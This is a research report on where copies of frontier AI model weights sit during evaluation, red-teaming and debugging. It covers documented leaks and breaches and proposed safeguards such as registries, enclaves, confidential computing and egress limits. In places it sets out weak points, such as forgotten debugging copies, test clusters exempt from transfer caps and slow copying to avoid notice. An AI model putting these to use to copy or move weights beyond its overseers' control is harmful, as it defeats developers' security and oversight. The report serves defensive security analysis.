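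The two job counts mostly measure brief copies of the weights and do not show how many files the jobs left behind. Weights in a server's memory disappear when the program stops, but a checkpoint on a disk stays there until someone deletes it. A thief could find it long after the test, as happened with Imperva's database snapshot.

### Checkpoint conversions at ByteDance

Training software splits a large model across many GPUs and saves the weights in pieces that match that split. A test that runs on fewer GPUs needs the same weights split differently. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's AI platform needed this conversion over six months.

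| Reason for the conversion | Number in six months | Share | Average per day | Average time with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 19,844 | 57% | 109 | 10 minutes |
| Moving a model to the next training stage | 13,080 | 38% | 72 | 11 minutes |
| Resuming training | 1,870 | 5% | 10 | 31 minutes |

Suppose training saved a model from eight GPUs as eight files, and the evaluation team had four GPUs. In the older method, a separate job downloaded the eight files from shared storage, converted them into four and uploaded those for the evaluation job to download. Shared storage then held two copies of the model, and the conversion job had also handled a full copy. The new files suited only one arrangement of GPUs, so a test on two GPUs needed another set. Wan and colleagues note that the converted files used extra storage.

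ByteDance's replacement, ByteCheckpoint, keeps an index of which file holds each part of the model. Each GPU in the evaluation job uses the index to read the parts it needs straight from the original files. ByteDance wanted to save time, but the change also meant that an evaluation no longer left a second copy of the model in storage.

The figure of 109 a day counts conversions, not copies. Several conversions may have involved the same checkpoint, which would mean fewer models were at risk. But the count leaves out tests that used the same arrangement of GPUs as the training run, because they needed no conversion.

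Not all of these were frontier models, either. The platform trained models that generate images and video as well as text, and its users included cloud customers as well as ByteDance's own staff. Jobs using the software that staff generally chose for large language models averaged 301 GPUs, while those using another common program, often chosen for image components and routine tests, averaged six. The count of conversions does not separate the two groups.

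The count also does not show how often ByteDance's engineers saved checkpoints to local disks while debugging. A checkpoint on a local disk is harder to track than one in shared storage because the shared system's permissions and access records do not cover it.

### Evaluation jobs at Shanghai AI Laboratory

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives a fuller record of Shanghai AI Laboratory's work, covering March to August 2023 on two clusters (groups of linked machines) with 4,704 GPUs in total. The lab developed language models on these clusters and ran its finished models for users on a separate one, so the development clusters were non-production environments.

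In one of the clusters, Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9 per cent of GPU jobs but only 0.8 per cent of computing time. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, made up 3.2 per cent of jobs and 94 per cent of the time. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in the six months, so nearly 19,000 were evaluations, or about 100 a day.

That is close to ByteDance's figure, but the two organisations counted different things. The Shanghai lab tested every checkpoint on about 60 question sets, and its original method ran each set as a separate job. If all the evaluation jobs worked this way, 19,000 of them would cover only about 310 checkpoints, or fewer than two a day.

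Under that method, each job loaded the model separately. The researchers timed a coding test on a small model with seven billion parameters. Loading the model and preparing the questions took more than a minute, nearly a third of the job. After the model wrote its answers, the GPU sat idle for the last 42 seconds while the machine checked whether the programs worked. In other tests, this checking can take up to 30 minutes.

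When many tests started at once, they all fetched the same model from storage and slowed each other down. The lab therefore built a scheduler that works as follows:

1. It finds out which machines are free.
2. Each free machine loads the model once from shared storage into its main memory.
3. The evaluation jobs on that machine copy the model from main memory to the GPUs.
4. Each job saves the model's answers and stops, and ordinary processors do the marking.
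5. After the evaluation, the scheduler clears the model files from the machines.

The lab tried this on a seven-billion-parameter model with 63 sets of questions. With one job per set, the machines would have fetched the model 63 times. With the scheduler, four machines fetched it only four times, and the evaluation finished 1.8 times as fast.

The lab wanted to give its developers quicker results, but the design also helps limit copies. GPUs hold the weights for less time, and nobody has to remember to delete the files afterwards, a step that Digi's staff missed.

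The lab also provides a rare count of debugging tasks, which made up 1.7 per cent of the 32,500 tasks logged on Kalos, or about 560 in six months (three a day). Their GPU requests ranged from a few to a great many. The logs do not show how many of the tasks loaded a trained model, and some may have used dummy weights or a model that had barely started training.

### Would a frontier developer's figures look similar?

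The Shanghai models had between seven billion and 123 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The lab also released models publicly, so it had less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to worry about stray copies.

Most of its evaluation jobs probably did not use even its largest model. They typically ran on fewer than four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Three such GPUs hold 240 GB, but a model with 123 billion parameters takes up 246 GB at two bytes per weight, so a typical job must have tested a smaller or compressed model.

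At two bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model would fill 25 of these GPUs, so it would need four of the lab's eight-GPU machines. Loading it separately for each of 60 tests would waste a lot of expensive computing time. It makes more sense to load the model once and send all the tests to the same server, which is easy to do with tools such as UK AISI's Inspect. A frontier developer could therefore run thousands of evaluations from a handful of loaded copies.

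Each copy probably also stays loaded for longer than it did in 2023, because developers now also test models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. One such test can take hours, while the Shanghai coding test took less than four minutes.

Developers may also need to test more than one version of a model. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with EU law, says that teams testing for a model's most serious risks should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures. That version may have its own set of weights. The code also suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most types of risk and test. This includes time to design the test and analyse the results, so the weights need not be loaded throughout, but test servers may be in use on and off for about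 a month for a major model.

These changes work in different directions, so neither Chinese count can be scaled up into a rate for frontier developers in 2026. The counts do show that both organisations routinely put weights on test machines during development, most often for evaluation.

### Where developers keep their weights

In 2024 OpenAI described its research environments for developing frontier models, which run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It called unreleased weights the most important thing to protect there. The weights are kept in research storage accounts, and staff need approval from more than one person for access, which expires after a set time.

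OpenAI describes how it stores weights in more detail than it describes the machines that load them for a test. It also says that research needs flexibility and that exceptions are sometimes vital, if other controls make up for them. It does not say how many exceptions there were or whether any involved weights.

Anthropic's 2025 account describes "secure computing environments where AI model weights reside" and restricted storage locations, but does not distinguish production environments from test ones. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. As at OpenAI, there were exceptions, and Anthropic listed reducing them as a next step.

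Anthropic's policy distinguishes "basic" insiders from "sophisticated" ones, who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who debugs a server with the weights loaded would count as sophisticated. Anthropic said its 2025 protections were not designed to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

In the account, Anthropic refers to extra checks on changes to "code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure", which might mean that some weights are also kept in code repositories. The phrase probably refers to repositories for the code that handles weights, since code repositories are poorly suited to files of hundreds of gigabytes. Anthropic does not explain further.

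Weights can also be stored outside a developer's own buildings and still be under its control. OpenAI's research storage was in Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic requires outside partners to match its security controls, including those on who can approve access to its models. A count of copies would therefore have to include those on other companies' machines.

Wan and colleagues report that Meta stored checkpoints from the training of Llama 3.1 in Tectonic, a separate storage system. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so this is weak evidence of how Meta guards models that it does not release.

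### What outside testers can reach

Outside testers could add copies of the weights in places the developer does not manage. The published arrangements suggest that the main one, with the nonprofit evaluator METR, usually does not involve such copies.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's workspace on its equipment and can use its internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The article does not say whether either group can read the weights. Since the METR team works on Anthropic's systems, the weights probably do not leave the company.

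The arrangement may give outsiders a better idea of how many test copies exist, but they may not be free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The study was not about how weights are stored, but details of a developer's research systems could be redacted for the same reason.

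When METR tests models from its own offices, it appears to use them remotely. METR (2026) says its staff reach unreleased models through API endpoints on private networks, where a program checks that each request is authorised. It gives each model a codename and lets only the researchers working on that evaluation see the model's answers. These precautions suit an organisation that has remote access to a model and keeps records of its output. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, someone who broke into METR might be able to use an unreleased model for a while but could not copy its weights.

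METR's access to other companies' models seems to follow the same pattern. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR says on its home page that these companies and Amazon have provided "access and tokens". Developers usually measure API use in tokens, so the wording suggests API access, though it does not rule out anything more.

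Government bodies test AI models, but it is less clear whether developers send them the weights. Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before their release and has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers.

There is some pressure to share weights more widely. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make test results hard to compare. The article adds that reproducing a test may require access to the weights. If a developer changes or withdraws a model behind an API, outsiders can no longer repeat the test. The developer could solve much of this problem by keeping an unchanged version available on its own servers. Anthropic, which was in early talks with Hugging Face about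 evaluation, aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support testers inside companies, including what access they should have.

### Access under the EU code

Under Measure 3.5 of the EU code, companies that sign the code agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of each model they have on the market, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They must also share any chains of thought. The duty does not apply if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed the code's risk assessment.

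Companies may provide this access in four ways.

| Form of access | Where the weights would be | Would they leave the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| API | On servers that the developer controls | No |
| On-premise access, "including transport" | On the developer's premises, with testers travelling there | Probably not |
| Hardware that the developer provides | On the hardware, or on a server that it connects to | Possibly |
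| Public download | On anyone's machine | Yes |

The code does not define "on-premise access", and the second row is based on the assumption that "transport" refers to the testers' travel. The hardware option could mean a locked laptop that only connects to the model, or a server with the weights inside. With a server, a copy of the weights could be in the tester's office, and its safety would depend partly on the tester's security.

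A developer can choose whichever form is appropriate, so it can meet this duty while keeping the weights under its control. The code neither requires nor prevents outside copies.

The code has separate rules for tests before release. Testers may need to see activations and gradients, and the developer must take the added security risk into account. Developers that give outside evaluators access must still follow the rule on background checks, which covers employees and contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights. This suggests that the drafters thought some testers might have that level of access, but it is not evidence that any have had it.

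The code may also lead companies to produce much of the missing count of setups that hold full weights. Signatories agree to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights, or to use another measure that achieves the same aim. The registry would include a checkpoint left on a debugging machine only if the engineer reported it or the developer's systems detected it. It might not include servers that hold the weights only in memory. Because the registry is internal, the public would not normally see the number.

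### Evaluation, red-teaming and debugging compared

Evaluation regularly puts full frontier weights on machines that do not serve users. This is close to certain for any frontier model that a developer tests before release. The two Chinese counts suggest that developers also test checkpoints during training, perhaps every day. It is much less clear how many copies this needs at once. One shared server could be enough, but separate teams might each load their own copy. Whether files remain afterwards depends on the software. ByteDance's older method left a converted copy in storage, while the Shanghai scheduler cleared the files it had made.

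**Red-teaming** probably adds a separate copy of the weights less often. In 2025 Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outside researchers to find prompts that reliably got past its safety filters, work that does not require the weights. A red team that starts before release needs a server running the model but can share the one used for evaluation. The main exception is a team that fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards, which can create a second full set of weights. Neither Chinese study counted red-teaming separately, so this judgement is based on how the work is done rather than on data.

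Some red teams attack the company's security rather than the model. OpenAI has hired outside specialists to try to break into its research environment, and Anthropic also pays for simulated attacks. If such a team succeeds, it may reach the real weights even if no test copy exists.

**Debugging** only sometimes requires a finished model's full weights, and the published evidence doesn't show how often. Shanghai's three debugging tasks a day were a small share of its work, and an unknown number of them used trained weights. At ByteDance, engineers often tested different settings at full size at the start of a large training run, because small trials did not always predict results at scale. A copy made then is worth little to a thief because the model has learned almost nothing. Debugging faults that appear late in training, or while a finished model is serving users, is more likely to require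 weights worth stealing.

Debugging copies may still be the hardest to track. Evaluation jobs start automatically and can be set to delete their copies, but an engineer who saves a checkpoint to a local disk while debugging has to remember to delete it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged exceptions to their controls. Urgent debugging is a plausible reason for such an exception, although neither company has said so.

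## Have model weights leaked from test, preview or research copies?

Model weights have leaked from copies that developers gave to researchers and customers. In October 2026, intruders also reached the development machines of a company that hosts AI models and accessed parts of its customers' weights. No confirmed case involves the full weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

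### Copies given to researchers and customers

Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, to researchers in February 2023, approving applicants case by case. According to CyberScoop, approved researchers received the full weights so that they could run and fine-tune the model themselves. In early March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The model soon spread through torrents, which let people download files from each other's computers, and one person asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the leak revived an argument about whether companies should do AI research in the open.

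The linked weights probably came from a copy that Meta had handed out, so nobody needed to break into the company. Once many people held complete copies, any one of them could make the model public.

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when files for a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online. Users who tested it suspected that it came from Mistral. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

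The leaked copy was compressed, but it still worked well. The Decoder reports that it beat the strongest version of Mistral Medium, one of the company's later models, in some tests, and that in one test it beat every model except GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 GB at four bits per weight, small enough to fit on a cheap USB stick. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace where a file came from, but this did not stop the employee from sharing it.

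Both models leaked through people who had permission to hold them. An outside evaluator that kept a frontier model's weights on its own server would create the same risk.

A leak before release matters less if the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, included a sample prompt that told the larger model "some details about you have leaked onto the internet". The prompt was about the model's design, so it doesn't show that the weights leaked early.

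### The theft from NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and images. In November 2022 its owner, Anlatan, sent GitHub a takedown notice (GitHub, 2022) for a user's repository that linked to downloads of Anlatan's leaked software and contained some of its server code. The original code was in a private repository that the user had no permission to open. Anlatan wrote that it had now caught the user twice distributing "our model and development code".

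The notice listed 23 other users' copies of the repository, so removing only the original would have left the links online. The repository's name described a version for computers with little graphics memory, which suggests that people could run the leaked model at home.

Anlatan did not explain in the notice how the files got out or whether it had stored the weights with the code. The NovelAI incident is therefore a leak of a commercial model's weights, but not a confirmed theft from a test system.

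### Fireworks AI's development machines

The closest match to the thefts of customer data from test systems happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, and a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, give this sequence:

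- On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began warning customers the next day and said it had detected no access to their models or datasets.
- On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines.
- On 24 October, the intruders went through that provider to reach the development machines. They ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data.
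- On 9 November, Fireworks published an updated notice. The intruders had accessed billing records, secrets such as access keys, datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to some customers.

The weights probably came from the second intrusion, since Fireworks had found no access to models after the first, though its investigators may have later learned more about the first one. It is also unclear whether customers' weights were stored on the development machines or the intruders used those machines to reach weights kept elsewhere. If the weights were stored there, Fireworks lost a copy, as Patreon did. Otherwise, its development system was a way into production.

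林 does not explain what "incomplete" means. A few pieces of a large checkpoint would be useless without the others. But if the files were add-ons from fine-tuning an open model, a thief could legally download the model itself.

The intruders may not have been looking for weights. 林 links the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into AI accounts and sell access to the models. Google researchers estimated that this could cost a victim up to $100,000 a day. Someone who only copied the files would leave fewer signs than criminals who run programs on a company's machines, because those programs use computing power that the company can measure and pays for.

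Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) also covered the updated notice. Fireworks appears to have discovered the first intrusion itself, unlike the organisations whose test data leaked.

| Case | Why the copy existed | Did it hold the full weights? | How it got out | First public sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Unknown; the service used the model commercially | Apparently | Unknown | Download links online |
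| LLaMA, 2023 | Research by approved outsiders | Yes | Someone shared a download link | A post on 4chan |
| Miqu, 2024 | Early access for a customer | Yes, compressed | A customer's employee released it | Files online, which users tested |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Unknown; intruders reached development machines | No | Stolen credentials and an attack on a cloud provider | The company's own notice |

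### Security failures at frontier developers in 2026

Frontier developers also had several security failures in 2026, though none of the published accounts describes a theft of weights.

In April, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing an unnamed source and documents, reported that members of a private online forum gained access the same day and kept using the model regularly. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report of access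 "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

This leak came from a preview, but the group could only use the model, much as a paying customer would, and Anthropic could end that access by closing the route they had used.

The month before, Anthropic had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of its source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company blamed a packaging error and said the release exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. Days earlier, it had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported both mistakes.

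In May, a criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in software packages that developers install. It then asked roughly $25,000 for about 450 code repositories that it said came from Mistral. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the files included code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models. Mistral confirmed that the attack had contaminated its software development kit, the package customers use to connect to its models, but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence at the time that the files were genuine. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an automated incident record, also lists training data among the stolen material.

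The files are unlikely to have included a large model, because TeamPCP advertised only about 5 GB. Even at four bits per weight, 5 GB holds only 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of a trillion-parameter model.

According to Notebookcheck (2026), the same attack also hit OpenAI and GitHub, and mainly targeted source code and developers' credentials. Stolen credentials could matter more than the code, because a thief can use them to look for files in other systems, as the intruders at Uber did.

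### Keys on GitHub and an open database

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz looked for leaked secrets at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. According to its *Exposure Report*, 65 per cent of the companies it examined, or about 30, had leaked "verified" secrets, such as access keys, on GitHub. Wiz left out the few companies that had no presence there.

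Its researchers searched places that ordinary scans often miss, including each repository's full history, automated logs, and deleted forks (a fork is a user's own copy of somebody else's repository). They also searched the personal accounts of people who seemed to work for the companies. One company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub but no public repositories.

The secrets opened different things:

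- Keys belonging to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, would have let a stranger list the members of its organisation.
- ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, had left a key to its own paid service in a plain text file.
- A token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models that one company kept on Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing models. Wiz did not have permission to name the company.
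- Employees of the same company had leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. These exposed the training data of many private models.

The Hugging Face token is the strongest published evidence that a leaked key could give access to a store of private weights. Few companies would serve 1,000 different models to customers, so many of the models in the store were probably experiments or intermediate versions. Wiz found the token but did not report that a thief had used it, or give details of the models' size or importance.

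Wiz sells security tools, including ones that look for leaked secrets, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. Outsiders can check some of its work, because the Forbes list is public, Wiz describes where it searched, and LangChain and ElevenLabs can dispute what it wrote about them. They can't check the 65 per cent figure, because Wiz did not publish the full list of companies with leaks. The claim about 1,000 models is equally hard to test without the company's name. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* attributes the findings to Wiz.

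Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the companies never arrived or got no reply, so some of the keys may have kept working after Wiz found them.

In January 2025 Wiz also found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone could reach without a password. It was exposed at two internet addresses, one of which began with "dev", a common label for a development system. Wiz found it within minutes by listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public addresses and checking them for unusual network connections. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch.

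The address alone does not show whether this was a test system. InfoQ (2025) also gives the second address, whose name refers to a login process. The logs came from DeepSeek's services and included real chats, so the database may have supported the live service despite its development label. Either way, outsiders could read production data there.

Wiz did not report finding any weights. It warned that, depending on the settings, an intruder might have been able to read other files on the server, but did not try this itself. Stolen weights would also have been worth less at DeepSeek than at a company with closed models, because DeepSeek had made its R1 model openly available (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

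### Why a lack of known thefts proves little

The leaks of LLaMA and miqu are poor guides to how a closed frontier model might leak, because the developers had already given the weights to outsiders. The NovelAI and Fireworks cases are closer, since intruders took or accessed models that a company meant to keep private. But NovelAI's model was specialised, and the files at Fireworks were incomplete. The Mythos case involved a frontier model, but the forum's members had no reported access to its weights.

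When a thief copies a checkpoint, the original file stays in place and the model still answers customers. The developer can notice the theft only if it has records of who read the file or how much data left the network, and someone looks at them. The LLaMA, miqu and NovelAI leaks became known because people put the files online, which a government or rival company using a stolen model in private would avoid.

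A simple calculation shows roughly how much we can infer from the lack of reported thefts. It assumes 100 AI developers, 20 of which have had weights stolen, though these numbers are invented. The last column gives the share of apparently safe developers that have actually had a theft.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Thefts made public | Thefts still hidden | Developers with no known theft | Share of those with a hidden theft |
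|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 82 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 98 | 18% |

A record with no thefts would cut the estimated risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent if nearly all thefts became known, but would hardly change it if only one in ten did.

The top row is probably about right for a thief who publishes the weights. Users began testing miqu without being told what it was, and a leaked frontier model would attract far more attention. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has released one.

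The lower rows look more plausible for a thief who keeps quiet. Outsiders alerted most of the organisations that lost customer data from test systems, often because a criminal had used the data or demanded money. The European rule that Uber broke by reporting its breach late covers personal data, so a theft of weights alone would not trigger it. A developer that found a theft might also have commercial reasons to keep it private. Hurel and colleagues make a related point about outside testing, noting a gap between publicly identified risks and those that could exist.

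There are some reasons to give the lack of reported leaks more weight. Moving hundreds of gigabytes of frontier weights out of a well-monitored network is harder to hide than copying a customer table, and frontier developers can spend far more on monitoring than a parenting retailer or a sports confederation. People also talk to the press, as when a source told Bloomberg about the Mythos group while its members were still using the model. But a person with a working login to a test system may not need to pass through the best-guarded part of the network, and a thief can copy a large file slowly to avoid notice.

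## How can a developer limit such copies and notice a theft?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies a 1 TB model to a debugging server on Monday, finds the fault by Wednesday and forgets about the file. The company could have blocked the copy, limited how long it was kept, made it harder to move out of its systems or set a trap to detect anyone who opened it. Researchers and regulators have proposed measures of each kind. Developers have said publicly that they use only some of them, and several measures work less well on a test copy than on the original.

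### Knowing where the copies are

Under Appendix 4 of the EU's *Code of Practice*, companies should protect unreleased weights by keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". They should also control access to every device that stores these weights and receive an alert if someone copies them to a device the company does not manage.

Both measures could miss the forgotten file. The copy sets off no alert because the company manages the debugging server, and staff may not have entered it in the registry. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting weights, accepts that researchers may make untracked copies. It says a developer must either make improper copies impossible or search its network for them regularly. A search can look for very large files, though it will also find training data.

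The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Appendix 4. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).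 Enforcement for older models starts a year later than for new ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The code's security rules do not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The rules can therefore stop covering a test copy as it ages, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from it.

### Fewer copies in fewer places

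The third of RAND's five security levels for weights should stop most organised criminals and insiders. At that level, a developer keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, which can include the research environment, and employees can't make further copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make one. RAND recommends these limits because a thief can take the weights from a poorly protected copy, however well the developer guards the others.

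Under these rules the engineer would have to work on a server that already held the model, through software that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND suggests three ways to do this:

- The engineer can use only a few functions that the security team has checked, such as sending a prompt and getting an answer.
- The engineer can run any code on the server, but the server sends back very little data.
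- The engineer can work freely in a guarded room whose computers have no outside connection.

RAND concedes that popular debugging and interpretability software meets none of these conditions, because it gives its users the full weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design. SL5 is RAND's fifth security level, which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft puts a developer's most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", sealed areas within a larger network that has no outside connection.

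| | Inside a weight enclave | Elsewhere on the closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, inference, fine-tuning and study of model internals | Other research, including experiments that AI models write and run |
| Software | Only code that staff have tested and signed | Code without a full human review, in confined machines |
| Models | The protected ones | Less capable ones |

An ordinary evaluation fits this design well, because the test script runs outside and sends its questions to a server in the enclave, so nobody needs another copy of the weights. A red team that wants to fine-tune the model has to do so inside the enclave. Debugging fits worst, because the draft bans interactive coding there. An engineer who wanted to try a small change on the real weights would first have to get it tested and signed.

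Each enclave must also sit in a single building. Large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but that does not mean their companies follow it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the group behind the draft, says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of the fifth level.

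### Approval by a second person, with an end date

OpenAI handles requests for access to its weights through an internal service called AccessManager. In 2024 the service used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest permission sufficient for the task, because people otherwise tend to rely on broad ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require a second person's approval and make permissions expire. The SL5 draft also requires one approver to be a specially vetted custodian.

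With this control, an intruder who steals one employee's password can't open the storage alone. It gives much less protection to a copy that already exists. If the engineer's permission lapses on Friday, they lose access to the central storage, but the copy is still on the debugging server, and anyone who can log in there may be able to read it.

Evaluations cause a different problem because programs start them. At ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory, programs started about 100 jobs a day. Nobody could properly review that many requests, so a developer is likely to give the program a standing permission. The intruders at Uber in 2016 used credentials with standing permissions. It is more practical to have two people approve the program and every change to it, and then let it run. RAND recommends this for code that handles weights.

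### Deleting the copy after use

Under the EU code, a company should protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It should decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory. Under that rule, the engineer could load the model on the debugging server but not leave an unencrypted copy on its disk.

Deletion is easiest to arrange for evaluations, because the program that starts a job can also delete the job's copies when it ends, as the Shanghai laboratory's scheduler did. OpenAI's account of its research environment does not mention deleting test copies.

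A clean-up step at the end of a job doesn't run if the job crashes first, and a crash is often the reason for debugging. A server backup can also preserve a file that the engineer has deleted. A developer can make leftover copies unreadable by encrypting each temporary copy with its own key and destroying the key on a fixed date. Neither deletion nor key destruction helps if a thief has already taken a readable copy.

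### Keeping the weights sealed while a server uses them

Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to protect weights while a server is using them, when ordinary encryption no longer does. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip sets aside a sealed area of memory that the rest of the machine, and the person administering it, can't read.
2. The sealed area creates an encryption key and never lets it out.
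3. It sends the weights' owner a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.
4. If that software is an approved version, the owner sends the weights in a form that only the sealed area can decrypt.
5. The approved software runs the model and lets out only the answers.

Someone who copied the disk of such a server would get encrypted data and no key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology for AI chips was not ready for production. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have since published a paper on how to design such a system for answering users' requests. The paper sets out design principles, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic runs its own models this way.

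Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks. A thief might also get weights out by combining individually approved operations.

A sealed server suits evaluation because the software running the model seldom has to change during a test. Engineers who are debugging usually want to change the software and inspect memory, and the server is sealed to prevent both. Sealing would also block a full crash dump, which could otherwise leave behind a copy of the weights. But if the company lets engineers turn the protection off to find a fault, the weights are as exposed as they would be on an ordinary server.

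### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It suits model weights because they are much larger than the text a model writes. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 11.6 days to move a 1-terabyte model. At the same speed, the network could still send out more than 300 answers of 500 words every second.

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, but a thief may need only a copy compressed to four bits per parameter, which is half the size. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, because part of a model may be useful on its own and compression may improve.

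| Egress limit | Full model (1 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 28 hours |
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 14 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 17 minutes |

RAND recommends far lower limits than any in the table. At its fourth security level, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored hackers, the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5 per cent of the model's size. Hardware should enforce the limit, for example through cables that can't carry more. For a 1 TB model the limit is 50 GB a year, so even 100 GB would take two years to copy out. An evaluation that produced 10,000 answers of 500 words would use about 30 MB of the yearly allowance.

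Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind, which let it block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. It expects the limits to become low enough that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. OpenAI's 2024 account says that its research environment can send data only to approved internet addresses, but does not mention a cap on the amount.

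The limit on transfer speed has to cover the test cluster as well as production. Suppose a company caps transfers at 1 MB a second, but only on its production network. Copying the model to the test cluster would take 11.6 days at that speed, so the company exempts those transfers. If the test cluster has an ordinary internet connection that carries 100 MB a second, an intruder there can remove the model in under three hours despite the production cap.

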